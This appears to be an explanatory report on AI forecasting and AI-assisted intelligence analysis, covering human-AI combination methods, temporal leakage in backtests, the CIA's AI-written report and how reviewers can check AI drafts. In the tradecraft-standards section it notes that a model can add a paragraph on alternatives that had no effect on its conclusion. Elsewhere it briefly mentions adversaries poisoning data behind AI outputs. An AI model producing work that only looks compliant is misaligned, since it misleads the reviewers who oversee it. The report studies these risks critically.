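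| People are right on 50% of the AI's mistakes and 75% of the rest | 80 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 80.0 |
| All errors independent, people 70% right | 90 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 86.8 |
| People are right on 95% of the AI's mistakes and 70% of the rest | 90 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 90.9 |

In the second row, the two people think so alike that their agreement is weaker evidence, and the threshold for the AI falls from 84.5% to about 75%. In the third row, the questions that are hard for the AI are also hard for the people, so the benefit disappears even though their overall accuracy is still 70%.

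The last row is the hopeful case for intelligence work. The analysts have secret reporting on exactly the questions that the AI gets wrong, so two people who are right only 73% of the time overall can improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time. If the secret reporting mostly covers questions the AI would have answered correctly anyway, it can correct few mistakes.

Whatever the correlations, the tree is more accurate than the AI if two people who both contradict the AI are right more than half the time. An agency could check this from its own records.

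### Results on forecasting questions

Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets, two of them on forecasting. The first had 52 yes-or-no questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, with answers from 111 paid workers and SAGE's best model. The workers had seen news and charts but no model forecasts. The second had 422 questions from ForecastBench, with answers from 500 members of the public and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024.

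The tree was more accurate than a three-person majority vote by 10.4 percentage points on the competition questions and by 4.5 points on ForecastBench. It also beat majority votes of 15 people in all six datasets. It needed 28% fewer human judgements than the three-person vote on the competition questions, where it saved the least work.

But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. This is partly explained by the competition questions, where people agreed with one another far more than with the model, even after allowing for chance, and the AI has only one vote of three. Two people who agree always decide the answer, so the AI can't gain influence in the tree as its record improves, as it could in a weighted average.

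The researchers simulated the procedure by replaying old answers in every possible combination, so the second person never knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed. In an office, that person probably would know, and might side with the colleague out of loyalty or with the AI for fear of blame. Either choice would break the independence that the calculation assumes.

The researchers also turned every probability into a yes or a no, so a person's 51% and 95% counted as the same answer. This discards much of what a minister needs. A 20% chance of a coup may justify moving an embassy's staff, but the tree would normally record it as "no". To address this, the agency could lower the threshold at which the AI's forecast counts as "yes". If the threshold were 10%, an AI forecast of 20% would count as "yes", and both people would have to disagree before the final answer became "no". This would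 reduce missed coups but increase false alarms.

An agency could also adapt the idea to probabilities, for example by consulting a second analyst whenever the first analyst's forecast differs from the AI's by more than 20 percentage points. Berger and colleagues did not test such a version, and the agency would need a rule for combining the three probabilities into one.

### When combinations beat the better partner

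The AI's lead over the tree fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed tasks such as spotting fake reviews and classifying images. The review reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

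| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People and AI together did clearly better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were the stronger partner (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

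In one experiment in the review, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with AI advice 69%. When the task was identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with AI advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. If so, human input is most valuable on tasks where people outperform the AI, and in forecasting there are fewer and fewer of these.

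This seems to conflict with the finding that a mix of market prices and AI forecasts beat both, but the two results differ in who sets the weights. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. A person may discount a surprising answer or give too much weight to their own opinion, while a formula uses weights learned from past scores. The review is therefore evidence against letting the weaker partner decide case by case, but it provides little evidence about combining forecasts by formula.

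The update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, which includes language models. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review, and finds the same pattern. Only 54 of its 451 experiments also tested the AI alone, so the comparison with the better partner rests on a small share of the evidence. Leaving out unusual experiments changed the estimate from −0.35 to −0.20, a smaller but still statistically significant loss.

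AI agents did nearly all the work for the update, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI from another company agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. Errors could remain, but only many errors, mostly in the same direction, would reverse a result that the earlier, manual review also found.

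In the update, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review found losses when people chose between fixed options, and a gain that was not statistically significant when they created something open-ended. Estimating a probability is closer to the first kind of task, and writing an assessment is closer to the second. An agency might therefore benefit more from using AI to help analysts draft assessments or search for neglected hypotheses than from asking analysts to adjust the AI's probability. These patterns come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain them.

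### Whether volunteers can stand in for analysts

No experiment in this section tested intelligence analysts on their own subjects with secret reporting. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) provides the closest evidence, comparing lay people with professionals who regularly made forecasts. According to a summary of a talk by Logg, published by NSI, these were national security professionals. They relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. A trial with volunteers may therefore overstate how much analysts would rely on an AI's advice.

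That study predates chatbots, which can argue for their forecasts and answer objections, so analysts may respond differently now. The pathologists also show that experts can give an AI a great deal of weight. Evidence on experience in general is mixed. The 2024 review found no significant difference between types of participant, while *AutoAnalysis* found that people recruited through online work sites gained less from AI than others. Schoenegger and colleagues found that more and less skilled forecasters benefited equally, but measured skill with only a few short questions.

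Analysts also differ from volunteers in ways that measures of skill don't capture. They know the subject, have colleagues to consult, and must defend a judgement to reviewers months later. A volunteer paid $5 to answer six unfamiliar questions has good reason to accept the chatbot's forecast. Analysts probably also move towards advice, since such different groups do, but they probably don't gain the same amount from AI, because the gain depends on how much the person knew beforehand.

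The confirmation tree's arithmetic applies to analysts as well as volunteers, but only an agency can supply the numbers. It would have to ask two analysts to record separate forecasts before either consulted the AI, then score all three answers later. If errors were independent, and each analyst was right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, both analysts would contradict the AI on about 13% of questions. After 200 questions, the agency would have only about 26 cases from which to judge whether its analysts should be able to overrule the AI.

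## A US-UK proposal for AI-assisted strategic warning

The people in those experiments all had a question to answer, but an agency also has to notice threats that nobody has asked about. Strategic warning means telling policymakers that a serious threat or change is developing, early enough for them to act. In April 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, published a joint plan for using AI to provide such warning, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025). Under the plan, analysts would compare the outputs of many models and might start checking information later than they do now.

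### What stood in the way in 2025

Balakrishnan and colleagues reviewed three years of research, examined commercial tools and interviewed people in the British and US governments, universities and technology companies who make or use models of conflict. The report identifies interviewees only by sector and month of interview, and it often bases a claim on one or two of them. It is a useful guide to what informed people thought possible, but it doesn't test any system.

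The researchers concluded that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints with high accuracy. One obstacle was a shortage of data. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, which are common and well recorded, but wars and coups are rare and their causes vary. Most conflict datasets hold hundreds of samples at best, and the researchers wanted tens of thousands. Agencies also record little about what keeps a country stable, so a model may learn what comes before violence but not what prevents it.

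The other obstacle was that one person's decision can start a crisis. Leaders may act on impulse, and even good secret reporting may not reveal what they intend. The Arab Spring began after a fruit seller set himself on fire, and no intelligence agency would have thought him important enough to track.

The report therefore recommends using AI to track signs of rising risk, and to work out the possible consequences as soon as a shock occurs. A minister might learn that a government has become unusually fragile, but not the day it will fall.

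### Three types of model

The report sorts existing models by what they predict. Each type could contribute something different to the minister's question.

| Output | Time window | Possible use for the minister's question |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a country | Years | Whether the country is becoming less stable |
| Outcome of an expected event | Weeks to months | Who will probably win a scheduled confidence vote |
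| Location of an event | Days to weeks | Where troops are gathering before a possible coup |

The most specific forecasts give the least warning. A two-year risk score leaves time to act, but Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that policymakers hardly need a model to know that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Models that predict locations often forecast a week or less ahead and cover a few closely watched places, such as Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait. A risk score is probably most useful when it changes suddenly for a country that few analysts follow.

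### Three phases

The plan starts with data and ends with a simulation of how conflicts develop.

| Phase | Main work | Staff | Start-up cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Collect and label data on conflicts to a common standard | 40–300 | Under $10m | $10–60m |
| Two | Run many separate models, whose outputs analysts compare | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560m | $240–460m |
| Three | Build one platform that simulates conflicts thousands of times | 400–600 | $520–1,060m | $80–120m |

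These costs are very rough, because the researchers borrowed them from a 2019 US estimate for new military space organisations. They also warn that the final phase could need far more staff.

Phase one would cover familiar data, such as share prices and satellite images, and less familiar data, such as dating-app data that reveal where troops are. It would also record leaders' beliefs and biases. In phase three, developers would add synthetic data because there have been few real conflicts to learn from. The synthetic data might help train a model, but they couldn't show that the model's assumptions were right, since the same assumptions would probably have shaped the data.

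### Comparing many models

In phase two, each model covers a different region or kind of data. A company might search public sources across Southeast Asia, while government models handle secret data on particular groups and top secret data on individuals. An analyst with the right clearances then compares the results. Separate systems are easier to secure than a single combined one, and they make it easier to trace where an output came from.

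The analyst treats each output as a data point, not as finished intelligence. In Egypt the price of subsidised bread is an important sign of instability, while in Nigeria oil matters more, so an analyst with local knowledge might discount a model that treated food subsidies the same way in both countries.

The report is much less clear about what to do when the models disagree. Suppose four models that use the same news archive estimate a 60% chance that the minister's government will fall, and a fifth, with secret reporting on the army, estimates 15%. The four may all be making the same mistake, so the analyst needs to know which data the models share and how accurate each has been on similar questions.

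Balakrishnan and colleagues want performance measures for each model, but they also write, citing one academic, that models in phase two need only be thought-provoking, not accurate. That standard is fine for a tool that suggests hypotheses but poor for one that produces probabilities, because even a bad number can sway an expert. The agency could instead combine the probabilities by formula and ask the analyst to explain any departure from the result.

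### Checking information later

Balakrishnan and colleagues write that human analysts "will always be required to validate information" and to show that they know where it came from. They cite two interviews, one with an academic and one with someone from industry, which is thin support for a claim about all future systems. The claim is more plausible for checking sources than for adjusting probabilities, because an analyst who would only make an AI's forecast worse might still recognise a forged document.

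The researchers add that involving people only later in the process would free staff for other work. They don't estimate how much time this would save. Most of the saving would presumably come from the early stages, where a system could translate, sort and summarise reports without a person checking each step.

Mistakes at those stages are also the hardest to find in a final review. A reviewer can check a sentence in the draft against the report it cites, but the draft contains no trace of a report that the system discarded. Three models given the same mistranslated intercept could agree because they share the error.

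Checking a sample of the discarded material would help only partly. Suppose a system sorts 2,000 reports and passes 40 to the analyst, who also reads a random 100 of the other 1,960. If the system wrongly discarded 20 relevant reports, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one. If it discarded a single vital report, the chance is about 5%. An agency could use sampling to detect a filter that repeatedly discards relevant reports, but it would probably miss a single vital one.

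Phase two would also make errors harder to trace because developers would keep retraining and reweighting the models under human supervision. Unless the agency kept every old version, an analyst couldn't find out why a model gave a different answer last week. Speed has a drawback here too. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore institute, argues that strategic stability may depend on warnings not coming faster than people can understand them.

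### Testing a model on Pearl Harbor

Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest validating the models by giving them the information that analysts had before Pearl Harbor, 9/11 or the Arab Spring, and checking whether the models predict what followed. This could be a fair test of a statistical model trained only on earlier data. It doesn't work for an ordinary language model, because its training data include many later accounts of these events. Researchers call this problem temporal leakage.

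According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore what happened after a cutoff date is not a reliable solution because language models cannot consistently identify which of their knowledge dates from before the cutoff.

Even a slight leak can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a shift from the forecast a model would make without it towards the true outcome. If the leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way, it cuts the Brier score by a share of w(2 − w). Suppose a model without a leak would have given an attack a 20% chance, and the attack happened. Its Brier score would be 0.64 on the 0-to-1 scale. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 60%, reduces the score to 0.16, an apparent improvement of 75%. With w at 0.3, the improvement is still 51%.

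Zhang and Stadie's model implies that leakage distorts scores most when an event surprised people at the time and later text covered it heavily. Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and the Arab Spring meet both conditions, so they are close to the worst tests an agency could choose.

The choice of cases can also give away the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the visitor couldn't yet know it. Every case on the report's list ended in a crisis, so a model that always predicted a crisis would pass. The agency would have to include tense periods when nothing happened, as Balakrishnan and colleagues propose for phase three. It would also need all the reports that analysts received at the time, not just those that historians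 selected after learning which ones mattered.

### Ways to reduce leakage

One remedy is to train a model only on text from before the event. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models. Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT has one for each year from 1999 to 2024. An agency could test the 2000 version of ChronoGPT on 9/11 and the 2009 version on the Arab Spring.

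However, these models tend to be small and much less capable. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, two versions of Talkie-1930 scored 20 and 23 on knowledge questions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. Talkie-1930 did much better at matching the style of a period, but that helps little in forecasting. If a model like this failed to foresee Pearl Harbor, the agency would learn very little about the far stronger model it meant to use.

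*All Leaks Count* offers a remedy for current models that splits their reasoning into separate claims, dates each claim, and builds the forecast only from those that pass the date check. This should catch later facts that the model states openly, but it may miss cases where later knowledge influenced which earlier facts the model selected.

Researchers usually try to measure the leak for recent events by checking whether a model scores better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. But a model also has more legitimate information about the months near its cutoff, so its scores can decline over time without any leak. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still scored better on the earlier questions, although they could not have memorised any of the answers.

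Zhang and Stadie instead look for a jump in error at the cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one that cannot have been trained on the outcomes. Both methods need many questions, so they can help correct an average score but not the result of a test on one famous attack.

The most reliable test is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but note that the results can take months or years. By then, the models an agency is choosing between may be obsolete. The agency could shorten the wait by including questions that resolve within weeks, although success on these wouldn't prove that a model can give warning years ahead.

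### A war after the models' training

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, found a quicker approximation. They tested five models on the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, after the models' training data ended. For each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, they gave the models news articles published before that moment. The models then answered 42 questions with checkable outcomes, such as whether Iran would retaliate, and five broader questions, such as how the war might end.

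The researchers scored each forecast as 1 minus the distance between the probability and the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Energy and economic effects | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 0.67 |
| All questions | 0.72 |

The models did better at tracing the effects of disrupted gas supplies than at predicting what governments would do, which fits the report's concern about individual decisions. Their worst average score, 0.18, was on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. Li and colleagues say that many of the models underestimated how far states keep such commitments even when their survival is at stake.

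On 27 February, the models gave US strikes on Iran a 75% to 90% chance. The strikes came the next day, after news reports of a huge military build-up, which makes the forecasts less impressive. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, also gave about a 60% chance that Washington would prioritise sanctions or diplomacy, which is hard to reconcile with its 75% for strikes. The models also forecast a fairly quick settlement at first, and shifted towards a long war of exhaustion only as the fighting spread.

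The scores deserve little weight. Unlike the Brier score, this measure rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect to score 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%. Li and colleagues also did not compare the models with human forecasters, asked each model each question only once, and asked only about one war. They treat the scores as secondary to their analysis of the models' reasoning.

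Later news also seems to have leaked into at least one answer. When the researchers asked whether Iran would retaliate for the strikes of 28 February, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the chance at 95%. Its answer mentioned that Iran had already hit US bases and had a new supreme leader, who was appointed on 3 March according to the study. A likely explanation is that a news site updated an article without changing its date, a problem that Paleka and colleagues describe. An agency can avoid this by saving each document when it arrives instead of downloading it again for the test.

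### Raven Sentry

The report points to systems that have already forecast real attacks, including Raven Sentry, which Silicon Valley contractors developed with US special forces to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Balakrishnan and colleagues say it helps to demonstrate the clear advantages of AI, but they give it only part of a sentence and cite a 2024 article in The Economist. They give no accuracy figure and don't describe the system's inputs or what analysts did with its warnings. As they present it, the example is evidence of military interest in AI warning, but not of how well it works.

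An accuracy figure would mean little without more detail. Suppose the Taliban attack three of 30 monitored towns in a week. A system that never gives a warning is right about 27 towns, or 90%. A system that warns of attacks on six towns, including all three that are attacked, is also right about 27, but only this second system is useful to a commander.

Warnings are also harder to score when people act on them. If analysts relay a warning, troops reinforce the town and the Taliban call off the attack, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. A proper evaluation would need a record of every warning, what analysts changed, and what commanders did next.

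### What has changed since April 2025

AI forecasting has improved a great deal since the report appeared, and the best systems now roughly match superforecasters on public benchmarks. This doesn't overturn the finding about flashpoints, because a system can be accurate on average and still miss the rare events that matter most. But the improvement does mean an agency should retest one academic's view that human experts could spot a new conflict more efficiently than AI.

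Agencies also have less reason to finish phase one before starting phase two. The models in the Iran study worked from ordinary news articles, without a purpose-built conflict database. An agency could try a small version of phase two with existing language models now, and use better conflict data mainly to check the models' forecasts. Progress has probably helped less with predicting individual leaders' decisions, since the same study found political questions among the hardest.

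Phase three depends partly on AI systems that can carry out complex tasks, and these have improved quickly. But it also requires a well-tested general model of how conflicts start, which more capable AI does not provide by itself.

Balakrishnan and colleagues say the project needs funding at a strategic level and is too large for one country. They mention IARPA and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency as possible sources of funding, but name no funder that has committed money to any phase. The trade publication The Stack doubted that the two governments would cooperate, given the increasingly isolationist outlook in the United States. A trial of existing models on live questions would need neither a joint programme nor a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars.

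## Human validation at US intelligence agencies

The US-UK warning plan assumed that people would always check what an AI produced. A year after the plan appeared, the CIA announced its first AI-generated intelligence report. Public accounts differ on how much people took part, and none names a reviewer. The case raises the practical question, for any agency, of how much of an AI's draft a reviewer can check without redoing the analysis.

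### The CIA's first AI-generated report

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced the report on 9 April 2026 at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which had co-published the warning plan. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report.

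Other accounts differ on what the AI did. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by SCSP, which hosted the event, calls the report "AI-assisted". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarises an article in Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the AI wrote it without human involvement.

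These descriptions may all fit the same report, since an AI could write every word of a document that a person had requested, read and approved. A policymaker would want to know whether someone with the power to stop the report had read it before it was issued, but none of the accounts makes this clear.

The type of report is also unclear. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an enthusiastic write-up by a technologist who heard the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the branch that runs the CIA's spies. That directorate's reports mostly pass on what a source said, and analysts then use them as raw material. If this account is right, the AI may have written up a source's information instead of producing finished intelligence, and an analyst would still have had a chance to catch any mistake before it reached a minister. The other accounts do not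 mention the directorate.

Ellis was clearer about the future, saying that AI "co-workers" will be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within about two years. Defense One reports that they will draft key judgements, edit for clarity, flag trends and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, which are the agencies' rules for sound analysis. Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgements, which are the main conclusions of an assessment and often all that a busy minister reads. The experiments on advice suggest that starting from the AI's draft will pull an analyst's own view a long way towards it.

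The Decoder also reports Ellis's assurance that people will keep making the important decisions. Agencies could satisfy that by having a person approve every assessment before it leaves the agency, or by having a person supervise a group of AI agents and step in only when something looks wrong. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of agents within a decade. Such supervision is human validation only if someone still checks each output before a decision maker sees it.

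### Imagery products with little human handling

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says that some AI-generated products go to senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". The claim is plausible but weakly supported, because the piece gives no source and doesn't name the products or the agency that sends them. The most likely area is geospatial intelligence, the analysis of satellite and aerial images, which is the work of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). The claim follows remarks about a former NGA director and Project Maven, which applies computer vision to military imagery.

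Even if the claim is right, imagery is a poor precedent for forecasting. Suppose an AI counts 26 aircraft at an airbase that has 24. Anyone with the picture can recount them in a few minutes, so the agency can quickly measure the system's error rate and decide how much checking its counts need. But if an AI gives the minister's government a 20% chance of falling within six months, the agency can't check that estimate directly and has to wait for the outcomes of many such forecasts before it can judge the system.

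### What the rules require

ODNI wrote Directive 203, the source of the US likelihood scale, well before language models could draft an assessment. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards, which cover describing sources, expressing uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions and judgements, analysing alternatives, relevance to the customer, logical argument, consistency with earlier judgements, accuracy, and the use of visual material.

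The standards apply to a product whether a person or an AI drafted it, but an AI can appear to meet many of them without actually doing so. For example, a language model can easily add a paragraph on alternative explanations even if those alternatives had no effect on its conclusion. An AI co-worker that checks drafts against the standards may therefore be much better at noticing that a paragraph is missing than at recognizing that one is inadequate.

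In June 2026 the White House issued a memorandum on AI in national security. According to a trade-press article, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026), the memorandum ordered agencies to buy AI faster and work more with commercial suppliers. These orders concern acquisition and don't help reviewers judge what the AI writes. If they succeed, agencies will have many more drafts to check.

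The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told an Amazon conference that month that the agency would take "smart risks", experiment and correct course as it went. He added that good intelligence will always need good judgement and that "only people can decide which path to follow" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). The offices he describes buy technology, run it or use it in cyber operations. He mentions none that would score AI assessments against what later happened, and without scores the agency may not notice that it needs to correct course. Scoring could easily end up with no office responsible for it, as happened with the classified prediction market.

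A recent case suggests that correction can be slow even when people wrote the reports. In February, according to CIA (2026), Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products for failing to meet standards of tradecraft and political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after examining hundreds of finished reports from the previous decade, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed. The figure of 19 isn't a neutral measure of error, because the board advises the president and the CIA's leaders are political appointees. But later reviewers rejected products that earlier reviewers had approved under broadly the same standards. Either the original review missed serious faults or the later one found faults that weren't there, so approval by a human reviewer is weaker evidence of quality than it may seem.

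### Four things a reviewer can check

The Cipher Brief reports that CIA analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. It lists several open questions, including how much confidence to attach to a machine's conclusion and how to separate an AI's synthesis from human judgement. These questions are easier to answer if "validation" is divided into the tasks it covers.

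| Check | The reviewer's question | Possible without redoing the analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Does each cited report exist, and does it support the sentence? | Yes, for the reports the draft cites |
| Inference | Does the conclusion follow, and does another explanation fit better? | Only in part |
| Stated probability | Is the number right, and does the wording match it? | The wording, yes; the number, no |
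| Authority to release | May this go to these readers, and who answers for it? | Yes |

Sources are the easiest part of a draft to check. If each cited report takes five minutes to open and compare with the draft, a reviewer can check 12 in an hour without having to judge the forecast itself. But this check can't reveal reports that the system discarded, and a cited report may itself be AI-generated. The Cipher Brief says that an NSA programme automates translation and speaker identification in more than 90 languages. A reviewer who compares a quotation with a machine translation confirms only that two AI outputs agree, so someone should check important quotations against the original recording.

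Weak reasoning is harder to catch than a contradiction. A careful reader will notice if the army is loyal on one page of a draft and mutinous on the next. But suppose the draft's reason for expecting a coalition partner to stay is that its leader has just accepted a ministry. Nothing on the page is wrong, and only someone who knows that the same leader left two earlier coalitions shortly after taking a ministry would see the weakness. Most of an analyst's work is finding out such things.

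The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document usually omits the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed. It proposes that AI tools record each step so that readers can search and audit the work. Such a log would let a reviewer see, for example, that the system had considered a walkout and why it dismissed the idea. This would save a lot of time, provided the log records the reasoning that actually produced the conclusion.

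A reviewer can quickly confirm that the verbal term matches the numerical probability and that the draft keeps likelihood and confidence apart. But a reviewer who thinks the probability should be 35% rather than 20% has made a new forecast, and above a certain level of AI accuracy, letting people overrule the system makes results worse. Reviewers can more usefully check whether the system answered the minister's exact question, whether someone has already extremized the number, and how often events that the system put at 20% have happened. These questions have factual answers that don't depend on the reviewer's own forecast.

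The decision to release a report is quick by comparison. Someone has to confirm the classification, the readers' clearances and the agency's willingness to stand behind the judgement. At the SCSP event, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued for letting analysts experiment widely while keeping unrefined outputs away from policymakers. This is sensible because it puts the strictest control where a mistake can affect a decision. However, an agency may treat the signature approving release as all the human validation a report needs. The signature makes someone accountable, but it doesn't make the report more accurate if nobody has checked the sources or the reasoning.

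### What happens when the number of drafts rises

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 AI-written drafts in a month, and 10 are seriously wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the wrong drafts but also mistakenly holds back 10% of the sound ones. Four wrong drafts get through. The agency stops six bad reports but delays 19 good ones, about three for every bad report it stops.

Now suppose the AI writes 1,000 drafts a month and the catch rate falls to 40%. In the last column of the table, the AI has also improved, so only 1% of its drafts are seriously wrong.

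| | 200 drafts | 1,000 drafts | 1,000 better drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| Errors released | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| Sound drafts held | 19 | 95 | 99 |
| Total held | 25 | 115 | 103 |
| Share of released drafts that are wrong | 2.3% | 3.4% | 0.7% |

With five times as many drafts, the number of errors released rises from 4 to 30. If the catch rate had stayed at 60%, the number would have been 20, so higher volume accounts for 16 of the extra errors and weaker review for the other 10. One would expect the catch rate to fall if the agency doesn't hire more reviewers. A team with 100 hours to review 200 drafts can spend half an hour on each, but with 1,000 drafts it has six minutes for each, which isn't enough to open 12 cited reports.

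With the better AI in the last column, far fewer of the released drafts are wrong, although the total number of errors released is still higher than at the start. But only 4 of the 103 drafts that the reviewer holds should be held. A reviewer whose objections are mistaken 96% of the time will probably object less, and the catch rate will then fall further. An accurate system can thus lead even a conscientious reviewer to rely on it too much.

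The agency could ask another AI to screen the drafts first. If it catches half of the 50 errors and the reviewer catches 40% of the rest, 15 get through instead of 30. If it shares the drafting model's blind spots and catches only a tenth, 27 get through. These figures are optimistic, because the errors that survive the screening are probably the hardest to see. The CIA's AI co-workers will both draft judgements and check drafts, so it matters whether the same model does both. Ellis told the April audience that the agency wants several suppliers so that no single company can restrict its use of AI. This would also make it easier to have one company's model check another's.

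All of this depends on knowing the catch rate, which an agency can't learn from ordinary work because it can't count the errors its reviewers miss. It could estimate the rate by mixing drafts with known errors in with the real ones and stopping the planted drafts before release. It would need a fair number of them. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 36% to 81%, which includes both rates in the example. With 60 out of 100, it runs from about 50% to 70%.

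### Overreliance and the case for training

Very little public evidence shows how much intelligence staff trust AI. Speakers at the SCSP event worried about automation bias, the tendency to believe an AI's confident output, and especially about adversaries who might poison the data behind it. They suggested using small models trained on carefully vetted data to catch manipulated outputs before they reach a policymaker. The speakers were offering informed opinion, and the closest measurement, the earlier comparison of national security professionals with lay people, predates chatbots.

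An experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn was larger and more relevant, though its participants came from the general public. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with help from either a person or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers didn't assign people to levels of knowledge, so something else about the groups may explain the difference. Still, the pattern suggests that a short, enthusiastic introduction to AI could make analysts more likely to trust it too much.

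In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, an essay that has not been peer reviewed, Ellison (2026) argues for more demanding training. Ellison says analysts need to understand AI tools well enough to answer three sets of questions, but don't need to learn how to build the tools. The three sets are illustrated here with the minister's question.

| What the analyst should ask | Applied to a 20% chance that the government falls |
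|---|---|
| What was the tool built to answer, and is that what the decision maker needs? | Does it forecast the fall of a government, or unrest in general? |
| What data did it learn from, and do they resemble the present case? | Did it learn from coalition governments or mostly from military regimes? |
| What does the output represent, and what are its limits? | Is 20% a base rate for similar countries, or an estimate for this one? |

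Ellison also separates outputs that an AI has only sped up from those it has generated. This distinction helps reviewers. A person could have produced a translation, so a linguist can check it by redoing a sample and counting the mistakes. But a pattern that an AI finds across millions of records may be one that no analyst could have found unaided. The analyst then can't redo a sample and has to judge the method and the data instead of the answer.

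Ellison also warns that people examine an output less carefully when it agrees with what they expected. This would affect a reviewer who already thinks the government is safe. The essay presents no trial showing that training changes any of this. The SAGE team's lesson is an encouraging precedent, but its participants were making their own forecasts, not reviewing a finished draft. An agency could test a course cheaply by counting how many planted errors people catch before and after taking it, and comparing the results with those of an untrained group.

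### How much of the work an analyst can hand over

Training assumes that analysts should keep part of the job. *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, offers a way to think about which part. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes all intelligence as delegation. A policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations, so an intelligence service does the sensing, by recruiting sources and taking satellite pictures. The service also does the sense-making, because the policymaker can't process what it collects.

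An analyst who uses an AI passes on work that somebody else has already delegated. The minister agreed to rely on the agency, which has a record and people who can explain themselves, but hasn't necessarily agreed to rely on a model and may not know that one was used. A careful person delegates when they can judge the delegate's record, check a sample of the work and take the job back if it goes badly. Translating cables and counting aircraft meet these conditions fairly well. Judging whether a prime minister will stay in office meets them only if the agency has scored past forecasts and its analysts stay practised enough to take over.

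Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, takes a firmer position in the same journal. Pfaff treats sense-making as the core of analysis, including forming hypotheses, deciding between interpretations, assessing confidence, bringing out dissent and building consensus, and writes that "AI cannot think". Pfaff bases this partly on the answer a language model gives when asked, which is that it can generate patterns but not new knowledge. This is weak evidence, because a model's description of itself largely reflects the text it learned from. Pfaff's claim is also hard to reconcile with the best systems' forecasting scores, which suggest that they weigh evidence in some useful way, whether or not that counts as thinking.

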